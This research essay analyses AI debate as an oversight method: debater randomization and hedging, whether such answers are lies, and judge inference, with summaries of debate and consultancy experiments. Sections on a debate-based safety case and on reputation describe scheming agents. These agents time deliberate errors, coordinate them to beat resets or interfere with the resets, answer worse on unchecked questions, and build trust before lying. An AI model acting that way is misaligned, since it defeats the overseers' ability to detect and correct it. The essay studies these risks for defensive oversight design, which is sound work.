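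Language models can, however, learn to sample at prescribed odds. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for random draws from mathematical distributions. One version of the training used the exact next-token probabilities implied by each distribution, and the other used sampled answers. Both brought the models' draws substantially closer to the requested distributions, including kinds of distribution not seen in training. A debater could therefore probably learn to match odds it is given. But in a debate it would have to supply its own credences, and a reward for winning gives it no incentive to sample from them.

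### Different evidence can produce different answers

A debater's answers can still vary because of uncertainty if its evidence varies. Suppose that half of all proofs are sound and that each debater privately runs a check that gives the right result 70% of the time. The judge is the same as in the example above. Each debater does best by giving the answer its check supports, and it never randomizes. But over many sound proofs, it says "sound" 70% of the time and "flawed" 30%.

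In this case, the debater's credence in its own answer is also 0.7, but that match depends on half of all proofs being sound. If 60% were sound, a debater whose check supports "sound" would have a credence of 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, in that answer. If the check supports "flawed", its credence in that answer would be 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61. The debater would still follow the check in both cases, so it would still say "sound" for 70% of sound proofs, although it would never be 70% sure of any answer.

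This explanation differs from Harsanyi's, although in both a debater with a pure strategy can appear to randomize. The private bonus in Harsanyi's example affects only what the debater gains from an answer, so the debater is equally likely to say A whether A is true or false. Private evidence affects what the debater believes, so its answers follow the truth to some extent. More accurate checks would change the 70/30 split to, say, 95/5, while changing the size of the bonus would leave the odds in Harsanyi's example at 50/50. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that private differences are independent, but the two debaters' evidence is correlated because the same truth influences both checks.

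If a language model is asked a hundred times whether the same proof is sound, it gets no new evidence between runs. But it may reason differently each time, checking step 5 on one run and step 30 on another. The answer frequencies then partly measure how often its reasoning leads to each conclusion, which can differ greatly from how confident the model ought to be. Suppose it answers "sound" 70 times and "unsound" 30 times. If the runs were independent checks, each 70% reliable, and half of all proofs were sound, the odds that this proof is sound would be more than a hundred trillion to one. Real runs of one model probably share many of their mistakes, so the 70/30 split is much weaker evidence than that. How much weaker depends on how closely the mistakes are related, which we can't tell from the split alone.

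### What training for expected reward does to a mixture

The examples so far describe what an optimal debater would do. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine how the mixture changes while a model is still learning. They study why models trained on tasks with many equally good final answers keep giving only a few of them, which they call outcome-level mode collapse. They attribute the collapse to the objective itself, while other researchers often attribute it to too little exploration or a poorly chosen penalty.

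They simplify the task to a single choice between answers with fixed average rewards. The model adjusts a score for each answer, and these scores determine its answer probabilities. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability of answer *i* and *a*ᵢ for its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. If training follows the gradient of expected reward without any noise, then

d/dt ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

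Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's current probability because a model learns more often from the answers it gives more often. Suppose that A and B both earn 1 and C earns 0, and that the model currently gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side for A and B is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. A becomes more common relative to B, even though the two are equally good, because it started with a higher probability.

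Sinha and colleagues go further and say that the argument works even when all rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support this, because every advantage is then zero and the ratios don't change. (Noise in real training could still shift them.) They also describe the collapse as exponential. But with only two answers, the right-hand side is 2*p*₁*p*₂ times the difference in reward, which shrinks as one answer's probability approaches zero. Training still moves toward the better answer, but more and more slowly.

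Sinha and colleagues propose a correction, inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for each answer by the model's probability of giving it. Answers then no longer benefit from being common, and the model settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, if no reward is negative. In practice, the method estimates each answer's probability from how often it appears in a group of the model's outputs. They added this step to GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards within such a group.

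The correction had a large effect on a small language model, Gemma-3 4B Instruct. It had to propose hypotheses for problems with many valid solutions, and its score was the share of those solutions it found over repeated samples.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstruct 3D structures from a view of the top | 31.6% | 90.0% |
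| Find logical expressions that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

FlowRL, an earlier method designed to match the distribution of rewards, did about as badly as ordinary GRPO. But the benefit of the correction depended on group size. With groups of four, the model found only 17.6% of the causal graphs, presumably because four samples give a crude estimate of an answer's probability.

In a drug design task, the correction raised the number of distinct molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371. With stricter requirements on how chemists could make the molecules, the number rose from 1 to 1,478.

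A smaller experiment is closer to a debater's choice between two answers. A model moved through a grid towards one of two outcomes with the same reward. There were 35 paths to one outcome and 7 to the other. With ordinary GRPO, the model found both outcomes early in training but ended up choosing the one with more paths almost every time, despite an entropy bonus. With the correction, it kept reaching both at similar rates. A language model might likewise come to favor an answer because many lines of reasoning lead to it, even if another answer would win just as often.

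The correction would not generally make a debater's answer probabilities match its credences. Suppose the debater from the 60% example gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing against an opponent that always says A. Its chances of winning with A, B and C are 50%, 38% and 30%, so the corrected training would lead it to give those answers about 42%, 32% and 25% of the time. For the probabilities to match its credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, the reward would have to depend directly on whether the answer was true, over many questions that the debater couldn't tell apart. Even then, the debater would be right only 46% of the time, compared with 60% if it always answered A. Sinha and colleagues designed the correction for tasks with many good answers, where varying the answer does much less harm.

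Their theorem also assumes that the reward for each answer stays fixed during training. That is a reasonable approximation in the 60% example, where A is the best answer whatever the opponent does. There, training would gradually remove a mixture that only reflected the debater's credences. In a cycle, the reward for an answer changes as the opponent learns, because once one answer becomes common, the answer that beats it earns more reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training would also remove a hedge.

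## Is randomizing over answers a form of lying?

A debater who gives a false answer can lie without deceiving the judge, or deceive the judge without lying. Whether the answer is a lie depends mainly on what the debater believed, while deception depends on how the judge interprets the answer.

### What counts as a lie

Don Fallis's *Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition, which is that you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. Under a similar definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it.

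A lie doesn't have to be a false statement. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. By the standard definition, the prisoner has lied. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has not. So a debater that wrongly thinks a sound proof is flawed would be lying if it called the proof sound.

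Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intent to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated on an exam and denies it to the dean. The student knows the dean doesn't believe him, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson thinks the student is lying even though he doesn't intend to deceive, because he "warrants" his statement, meaning that he implicitly guarantees its truth. Some defenders of the standard definition reply that the student does intend to deceive. Other critics say he can't be guaranteeing anything if he thinks the dean already knows he is guilty.

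### Lying without deceiving, and deceiving without lying

Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) leaves the speaker's intent and the listener's reaction out of the definition of a lie. In its model, a sender knows the true state of the world and sends a message to a receiver. Each message with an accepted meaning places the true state within some set of possible states, and the message is a lie if the true state is outside that set.

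Sobel cites an experiment that gives this definition some support. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

Deception, by contrast, depends on what the receiver believes. In Sobel's definition, a message *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message *n* such that

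beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*,

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, *ρ* is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no probability, and the beliefs after *n* give it some. In other words, *m* mixes what the receiver would have believed after *n* with something completely wrong.

Suppose half of all proofs are sound, and a debater knows which ones. It always calls a sound proof sound, but it also calls a flawed proof sound 30% of the time. A judge who knows this strategy and hears "sound" thinks the proof is sound with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or about 77%. If the judge hears "flawed", it is certain that the proof is flawed. When the debater calls a flawed proof sound, it both lies and deceives the judge. The judge is then 23% confident that the proof is flawed, when the honest answer would have made it certain, so *p* is 0.23.

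A debater might lie only part of the time because it could get caught. Sobel describes a game by Kristóf Madarász in which a sender gains from making a good report but pays a larger penalty if the report is false and the receiver audits it. The receiver would audit often enough to deter lying if the sender always lied, but wouldn't bother to audit if the sender never did, which would make lying safe. In equilibrium, the sender reports good news honestly and lies about bad news some of the time. To keep the sender indifferent between lying and telling the truth about bad news, the probability of an audit must equal the gain divided by the penalty, which is 25% if the penalty is four times the gain. In a debate, the chance that the opponent will expose a false answer deters lying in a similar way.

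A lie doesn't deceive a receiver who knows how to correct for it. One of Sobel's examples is a letter of recommendation that exaggerates a candidate's abilities, when every reader knows how much to discount the praise. A debater that always gave the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions would lie every time, but a judge who knew this would always learn the truth.

People can also deceive without lying. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She went on a date with him the night before, but she replies, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Debaters can do the same in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, where no argument can be a lie but a debater can choose to reveal features that leave the judge further from the truth than other features would have.

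### A debater that knows the truth and hedges

The debaters in the three-answer example are lying in the ordinary sense whenever they call the proof flawed, because they know it is sound. They may randomize only to avoid being predictable, but people can lie for defensive reasons. In Carson's example, a witness testifies falsely because he fears retaliation from the defendant. Carson counts this as lying, though some philosophers reply that a coerced statement is not a genuine assertion.

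The hedging debater also seems to meet the standard definition's requirement of intent, if it has intentions at all. It wins when the judge upholds its answer, so when that answer is false, it gains from the judge believing it.

The standard definition also raises a difficulty when the judge is an AI model, because it requires the speaker to address someone it regards as a person. The encyclopedia lists robots among the things one can't lie to, though it notes that some philosophers disagree. But it also describes how people can lie to others through a machine, for instance by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. So a debater that convinces an AI judge of a false answer could be lying to the user who later reads the answer.

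The best defense of the hedging debater is that everyone knows it is playing a game. Carson describes two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay or the lowest they would accept. Because each knows that the other does this, Carson concludes that neither guarantees the truth of these statements and neither is lying. Two debaters who know each other's strategies are in a similar position towards each other. But they address their answers to the judge, and a user who receives the upheld answer will normally take it as a claim about the proof.

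### A debater that samples from its credences

Suppose the debater with a credence of 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C gives each answer with a probability equal to its credence. On 30% of runs it says B, which it considers 70% likely to be false. Carson's definition covers statements that the speaker believes are probably false, so saying B is a lie if the debater guarantees its truth and B is false. Whether it is a lie under the standard definition is less clear, because thinking that B is probably false is not quite the same as believing that it is false.

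Seana Shiffrin goes further than Carson, holding that people lie when they assert without qualification a claim they are agnostic about. By this standard even answering A may be a lie, because the debater assigns a 40% chance to A being wrong. The same objection would apply to a debater that answered A on every run.

This seems too harsh for a game in which every debater must answer. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam isn't lying, because everyone understands that an answer may be a guess. What a debater asserts by answering depends on the convention. If debaters are supposed to give the answer they think is most likely, only A is honest. If everyone understands that an answer is a random draw from the debater's credences, all three are honest.

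Sobel considers a similar problem in which the sender has imperfect information. If the language only has words for states, both sides may benefit when the sender says "the state is θ1" even though it only thinks θ1 is highly likely. A language that included probabilities would remove the need for this. Sobel isn't sure whether to call a false statement of probability a lie. A weather forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 95% and reports 5% seems to be lying, but an observer might find that hard to prove.

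Choosing a convention to suit the strategy would excuse every mixture too easily. Sobel points out that with a rich enough vocabulary, one can define the words so that the sender tells the truth in equilibrium. For the debater that calls 30% of flawed proofs sound, "sound" could mean "77% likely to be sound". The debater would then count as honest even when it called a proof sound knowing that it was flawed, and the meaning of "sound" would change whenever further training changed the debater's strategy. Sobel considers it more natural to fix the meanings independently of the game.

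The sampling convention passes this test, because it can be set in advance and a debater can break it. The hedging debater breaks it whenever it gives an answer to which it assigns zero credence, since a draw from its credences would never produce that answer. Most violations would be hard to detect, because an outsider can't infer the debater's credences or the odds it used from one answer. Someone must also tell the user that the answer is a random draw, or the user will probably read "B" as the debater's view.

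### A debater that errs through noise

A debater may also give a false answer by accident. Suppose it usually recognizes a sound proof, but on some runs a randomly chosen word early in its reasoning leads it to misread step 5. If it then concludes that the proof is flawed and says so, it has made an honest mistake. Alternatively, its reasoning might support "sound", but the random draw of its final answer might produce "flawed". This is more like a slip of the tongue, which Jennifer Saul's definition of lying explicitly excludes.

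Both descriptions assume that the debater has beliefs. Keeling and Street consider this unsettled, and Smolin and Wilder's experiments support it only in part. Intent is harder to establish. Training could make a false answer more common because it wins, even if the debater has no representation of what the judge will believe.

A definition based on function would avoid this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one that defines lying as any behavior "the function of which is to provide others with false information". On this view, a false answer is a lie if training preserved it because it misleads the judge, but not if it is an accidental leftover from training. But the definition is very broad, since it also treats withholding true information as lying.

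To tell the two apart, developers could check whether a debater's false answers are more common on questions where the judge is easy to mislead. If they are, that would suggest that the reward is sustaining them. But hard questions make honest mistakes more likely and the judge easier to mislead, so developers would have to compare questions that the debater finds equally hard.

### Does knowing the strategy protect the judge?

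Eilat and Neeman (2023) suggest that deception arguably makes sense only relative to what the receiver expects in equilibrium, since a sender can't deceive a receiver who doesn't believe them. A judge who knows the debater's strategy has the right expectations. In the example with flawed proofs, the judge hears "sound" 65% of the time and is then 77% confident that the proof is sound. It hears "flawed" the other 35% of the time and is then certain that the proof is flawed. Its average confidence that a proof is sound is 0.65 × 0.77 + 0.35 × 0, or 50%, which equals the share of proofs that are sound.

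This is true of any strategy the judge knows, because beliefs updated by Bayes' rule average to the prior, the judge's belief before hearing the answer. The debater can make the judge more confident in some debates only by making it less confident in others. Some economists therefore say that deception can't happen in equilibrium. Sobel cites Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, who count beliefs as false only if they conflict with the prior information and the strategies being played.

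Sobel agrees that a rational receiver isn't deceived on average, but argues that individual messages can still deceive it. In the example, the debater calls a flawed proof sound in 15% of all debates, which lowers the judge's confidence that the proof is flawed from 50% to 23%. The judge knows the debater sometimes does this, but can't tell these debates from the ones in which "sound" is true. Sobel's view of deception is more useful for a user who relies on a single answer, because errors in other debates don't cancel out the error in theirs.

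The judge is still better off listening. If it accepts every answer, it judges 85% of the proofs correctly, compared with 50% if it ignores the debater and guesses. Sobel makes the same point about a broad class of games, where the receiver could avoid deception by ignoring the sender but would lose useful information.

Real judges also don't know the debater's strategy. A judge who took every answer literally would believe that 65% of the proofs were sound when only half are, so it would be misled even on average. To correct this, the judge would need to know how often the debater says "sound" about flawed proofs, not just how often it says so overall.

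### Telling the truth to make a later lie believable

A debater could also tell the truth strategically. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and may later exploit this reputation. In his later paper, Sobel describes an equilibrium of this kind in which a sender deceives a receiver with opposing interests by telling the truth. Each honest statement makes the receiver more confident that they share interests, and the sender can later exploit that confidence.

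Suppose a user thinks a debater is equally likely to be always honest or to be an opportunist that lies on 30% of ordinary questions. The user checks ten answers, and all of them are true. Such an opportunist would produce this record with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the user's confidence that the debater is honest rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.028), or about 97%. An opportunist that instead told the truth on all ten questions could now lie about something important and expect the user to believe it.

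The record raises the user's confidence only because the user expects opportunists to lie on ordinary questions. If the user expected them to tell the truth until a question mattered, the user's confidence would still be 50% after ten true answers.

The first lie doesn't necessarily destroy the opportunist's reputation. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the 1985 model to senders whose private information is unreliable. Honest senders then make false statements too, so a false statement doesn't prove that the sender is dishonest, and an opportunist can mislead the public repeatedly without being fully found out. Debaters would benefit from the same ambiguity on hard questions, because a lie would look like an honest mistake.

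The debate reward alone gives a debater little reason to behave this way. If the reward depends only on winning the current debate, and the judge forgets earlier debates, building trust does not increase the reward. To have a reason to build trust, a debater would need a goal that extends beyond the debate.

### How a safety case counts deliberate errors

Developers may not need to decide which false answers are lies if they can make all false answers rare. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* takes this approach, defining honesty as giving correct answers and aiming to show that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. A hedge, an unlucky sample and a slip each count as one error, so developers don't have to find out what the agent believed.

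The disadvantage is that the same error rate can be more dangerous if the errors are deliberate, because a liar could save them for the questions that matter most. The sketch mainly addresses an agent that schemes to produce harmful outputs exactly where human judgment can't catch them. It therefore assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible consequence. It then argues that sabotaging the research would require at least some number Z of bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the developers reset it.

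How unlikely this is depends on how the errors are spread out. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 200 actions between resets, ε is 1% and Z is 10. The agent makes two errors per period on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 25,000. If the agent instead made ten errors in every fifth period and none in the others, its error rate would still be 1%, but it would reach the threshold in 20% of periods.

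Assuming the worst about each error doesn't solve this problem, because that assumption is about how harmful errors are, not how many occur together. The sketch also proposes calculating the risk from a probability distribution over the error rate, which could allow for occasional bad periods. But it says the argument fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across periods. Resetting the datacenter after each run, for example every 12 hours, is meant to prevent this. The sketch acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system.

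Two other safeguards work better against accidental errors than against deliberate lies. The developers keep retraining the agent through debates about its answers and actions, which should remove errors that the judge can recognize. They also debate each finished research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 30% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row only about 0.2% of the time. Repetition would therefore catch most errors that come from a fresh random draw in each debate, but not a model that deliberately defended the same false paper every time with an argument whose flaw the judge couldn't find.

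The sketch covers only settings in which a few errors can't cause a disaster. Where a single error could, even a very low error rate might not be safe enough. The sketch suggests that people may be more likely to catch an error the more severe it is, so the errors they miss would do little harm. This is more plausible for accidental errors, because a debater that lied on purpose could look for the severe errors that people do miss.

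## What can a judge infer from one sampled answer?

Suppose a debater calls a proof sound. How likely the proof is to be sound depends on how common sound proofs are and on how the debater chooses its answers. Bayes' rule combines the two. With quotation marks for the debater's answer and plain words for the truth about the proof, it reads

P(sound | "sound") = P("sound" | sound) P(sound) / [P("sound" | sound) P(sound) + P("sound" | flawed) P(flawed)].

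The judge therefore has to know how often the debater says "sound" about sound proofs and how often it says so about flawed ones. The debater's mixture on this proof gives only one of these rates, and the judge can't tell which without knowing whether the proof is sound.

How much a judge can infer from one answer depends on how the debaters answer for both sound and flawed proofs. The hedging debaters with three possible answers called a sound proof flawed six times in seven. Suppose that half of all proofs are sound and that these debaters call every flawed proof flawed. The answer "sound" would then prove that the proof is sound, while "flawed" would mean a 54% chance that it is flawed. If they still called sound proofs flawed six times in seven but did the same for flawed proofs, the judge could learn nothing from either answer.

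A debater usually responds to its evidence, since it can't respond directly to the truth. The probability that it calls a sound proof sound is a sum over the evidence it might have:

P("sound" | sound) = Σ P(evidence | sound) × P("sound" | evidence).

P(evidence | sound) measures how good the evidence is, and P("sound" | evidence) is the debater's strategy. A debater that has perfect evidence but sometimes answers falsely can have the same total probability of answering "sound" as one that faithfully reports weaker evidence.

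### Three debaters

The following debaters are illustrative. Half of the proofs they see are sound.

- Debater A knows whether the proof is sound and tells the truth 80% of the time.
- Debater B has evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. It always gives the answer it considers more likely.
- Debater C has the same evidence as B but samples from its credences, so it gives the answer its evidence supports with probability 0.8 and the other answer with probability 0.2.

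If A says "sound", the proof is sound with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. The calculation for B is the same, although B's errors come from its evidence and A's from its strategy. C is right if its evidence is right and the draw follows it, or if its evidence is wrong and the draw goes against it, so the total probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

One answer doesn't help the judge tell which debater gave it, because each of the three says "sound" half the time. If the judge thinks all three equally likely, it should be 76% confident in whatever answer it hears.

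A and B are equally informative only because sound and flawed proofs are equally common. Suppose instead that 90% of proofs are sound and all three debaters know it. Even when B's evidence points to a flaw, B is only 31% sure there is one, so it calls every proof sound and the judge learns nothing from its answer. A still calls some proofs flawed, and 31% of those are. C occasionally calls a proof flawed too, and is right 25% of the time when it does. So a judge can't apply a reliability figure from one set of questions to another without asking how the debater's strategy would change.

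### Asking the same question again

Developers can run the debater on the same proof many times. B has the same evidence on every run, so it always gives the same answer, and a single change of answer shows that the debater isn't B. Inferring that the debater is B takes more runs, because A or C would give the same answer ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and twenty times about 1% of the time.

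How much the judge learns about the proof from extra answers also depends on the debater. Suppose the judge gets ten answers, eight "sound" and two "flawed". If it knows that the debater is A, each "sound" multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by four and each "flawed" divides them by four, so the odds come to 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If the debater is C, the same calculation shows that C's evidence almost certainly supports "sound", but that evidence is wrong one time in five. Resampling removes the randomness that C added without improving C's evidence, so the judge can't get past 80% confidence that the proof is sound. If C could state its credence reliably, the judge would not need the extra runs. If the debater is B, the judge learns no more about the proof from ten identical answers than from one.

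However, resampling can't distinguish A from C. Both give an 80/20 split on every proof, and both favor "sound" on half of the proofs and "flawed" on the other half. They differ only in whether the answer they favor is true, which the developers can't tell from the answers, however many proofs they use, if they don't know which proofs are sound.

When both debaters in a debate answer freely, the judge hears two answers, which gives a small version of this test. If two copies of A choose independently and agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). Two copies of B with the same evidence always agree and are right 80% of the time. Two copies of C with the same evidence are right about 76% of the time when they agree. But if two B debaters had gathered their evidence independently, they would also be right 94% of the time when they agreed. Agreement between copies of one model may therefore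 be much weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies are likely to share their mistakes.

### Scoring answers to known questions

To distinguish A from C, developers need proofs they already know to be sound or unsound. They collect the debater's answers without telling it which proofs are sound, then score them.

Scoring one answer per proof gives a judge some evidence for telling A from C, since A is right 80% of the time and C is right 68% of the time. But on twenty proofs their expected scores are 16 and 13.6, and a gap of that size could easily be luck. Scores of single answers also can't distinguish A from B.

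A better test combines scoring with resampling. Suppose the developers ask about each proof eleven times and score only the more frequent answer. A's more frequent answer is right on about 99% of proofs, and C's on about 79%. The chance of a perfect score on twenty proofs is then 79% for A and 1% for C. With more runs per proof, the figures approach those in the last row of this table.

| | A | B | C |
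|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is right | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Split over many runs on one proof | 80/20 | 100/0 | 80/20 |
| The more frequent answer is right | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration test for base models was essentially this comparison. C would pass because the answer it gives 80% of the time is right 80% of the time, but A would fail because its answer is right more often than the frequency with which A gives it.

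A debater's most frequent answer can be false even if the debater knows the truth. The hedging debaters with three possible answers gave one of the false answers four times in seven. A developer who scored them on proofs like that one would find their most frequent answer wrong every time. A judge could still learn from a reliably wrong answer if they expected it to be wrong.

### When the tests mislead

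These tests assume that the runs are independent draws from a fixed strategy, and that B and C don't get new evidence between runs. If either assumption fails, one debater can look exactly like another.

Suppose each of a debater's runs is an independent check that is right 80% of the time. The debater can honestly report every result and still have the same record as A, with answers split 80/20 and the more frequent answer right nearly every time. A judge who only wants to know about the proof should trust the majority answer equally in both cases. But a judge deciding whether the debater lied also needs to know whether it gave false answers despite knowing the truth, and the record can't establish that.

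The opposite confusion is also possible. A debater that knows the truth might use some feature of the question, such as its wording, to decide when to give a false answer. It would then repeat that false answer on every run. If it does this on 20% of proofs, its record matches B's in every row of the table. Rewording the questions might expose the pattern, but only if the rewording changes the feature that triggers the false answer. A randomizing debater would also look more consistent than it is if its runs shared a memory or began with the same stored reasoning.

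The debater must also behave the same way on scored and unscored questions. Suppose A tells the truth 80% of the time on proofs that the developers can check and 40% of the time on proofs that they can't. A judge who relied on the scores would be 80% confident in an answer about an uncheckable proof, even though it had only a 40% chance of being true.

Even without planning to pass the test, a debater could have less reason to hedge on the questions that developers score. Hedging depends on the judge's errors, and people tend to make fewer errors on the kinds of questions to which they already know the answers. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing questions at random from those the debater really receives and asking experts to settle them afterwards. But debate is meant for questions that experts can't easily settle, and the scores would leave these out. Developers would also have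 to repeat the scoring after any further training or change to the regularization strength β, since either could alter the mixture.

### Why an assigned answer carries no information

In many debate experiments, the experimenter decides which answer each debater argues for. If a coin flip decides whether a debater argues that a proof is sound or flawed, the debater is as likely to say "sound" about a flawed proof as about a sound one. The two probabilities cancel out in Bayes' rule, so the debater's answer should not change the judge's confidence, and the judge can learn only from the arguments.

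In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned each. Michael and colleagues chose these odds to give the judge the same starting point as in a debate between the two answers. They also wanted to imitate a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people can't tell true outputs from false ones and so train a model merely to sound truthful. They note that a model trained this way may be right more than half the time.

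The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, and the questions were about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with language models such as GPT-4-Turbo as the experts. They ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer.

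| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would have been right exactly half the time, so the model judges did little better with consultants than they would have by flipping a coin. These models are now several generations old, and the exact figures matter less than the design. The experiment measures how well judges use arguments, but it can't measure how much they could learn from a model's choice of answer, because the models didn't choose their answers.

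### When judges trust an assigned answer anyway

More recently, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used assigned answers on a subject where the judges already had opinions. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, assessed claims from a fact-checked set of 121. In one condition, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In the other, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. Each condition had 448 sessions, and the judges recorded an answer before and after each session.

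Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small average change hides two large ones, which become visible if we pool the groups that Rahman and colleagues report separately:

| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

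The judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. The answers they accepted were true 56% of the time, compared with 49% of all the answers consultants argued for. The judges' agreement was therefore only weak evidence that an answer was true, and they would have done slightly better to keep their original opinions.

The consultant's effect also depended on the judges' own views. Accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among judges with mainstream views, but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups.

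Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Their Brier score, which is the average squared error of their probabilities (lower is better), was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' probabilities after consultancies were less accurate than if they had answered 50% every time.

In a separate part of the study, AI models replaced the human judges. After debates, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Models without such personas were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges. The debaters were still assigned their answers, so these figures don't measure what a judge would learn from a debater that picked its own.

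### What changes when the model chooses

A chosen answer can be informative, because a model that knows something about the question may choose the truth more often than not. Fabien Roger proposed using this in *Open consultancy* (2024). Roger argues that developers can let even an untrustworthy AI choose which answer to argue for, if they train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This relies on true answers being easier to argue for convincingly, much as debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

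Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested open consultancy and introduced a counterpart, open debate. In open debate, one debater (the protagonist) argues for the answer it prefers, and its opponent automatically gets the other one. The experiment covered nine sets of questions, each reduced to one correct and one incorrect answer. They fell into three types:

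- In extractive tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see.
- In closed tasks, such as mathematics and logic, everyone had the same information, so any advantage had to come from the debaters' greater ability.
- The multimodal task combined text with images that everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultants and debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B.

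Kenton and colleagues built open consultancy and open debate from conversations they had already run with assigned answers, so the models didn't choose a side during them. They also asked the debater model each question directly and treated its reply as its choice. For open consultancy, they kept only the conversations in which the consultant's assigned answer matched this reply. For open debate, they kept the existing debates and labeled the debater with the matching answer as the protagonist.

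The chosen answer was right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal ones, while an assigned answer was right half the time. The choice therefore gave the judge evidence about which answer was correct.

In open consultancy, the judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their accuracy was high when the choice was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when it was wrong, because the opponent gave them a reason to doubt the protagonist.

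On extractive tasks, open consultancy produced more correct verdicts overall. On the closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

A format can produce fewer correct verdicts and still give the judge more information. Suppose the choice is right 84% of the time, as it was on closed questions. Suppose also that in consultancy the judge accepts 90% of answers, whether they are true or not, and that in debate the judge accepts 80% of true answers and 50% of false ones.

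| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is correct | 77% | 75% |
| An accepted answer is true | 84% | 89% |

In this example, the consultancy judge's verdict adds no information beyond the model's choice of answer, since the answers the judge accepts are true exactly as often as answers in general. The judge's higher accuracy comes entirely from agreeing more often with a model that is usually right. Debate filters out some false answers but also rejects more true ones.

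### Should the judge just accept the choice?

With those numbers, a judge who accepted every answer without listening to the debate would be right 84% of the time and beat both formats. Even a judge who listens carefully may have little reason to overrule the model. Suppose, again for illustration, that the arguments alone would lead the judge to the right answer 75% of the time, whether or not the model chose correctly. The chosen answer is then 94% likely to be true if the arguments support it and 64% likely if they support the other answer, so the judge would accept it in both cases, though with different confidence.

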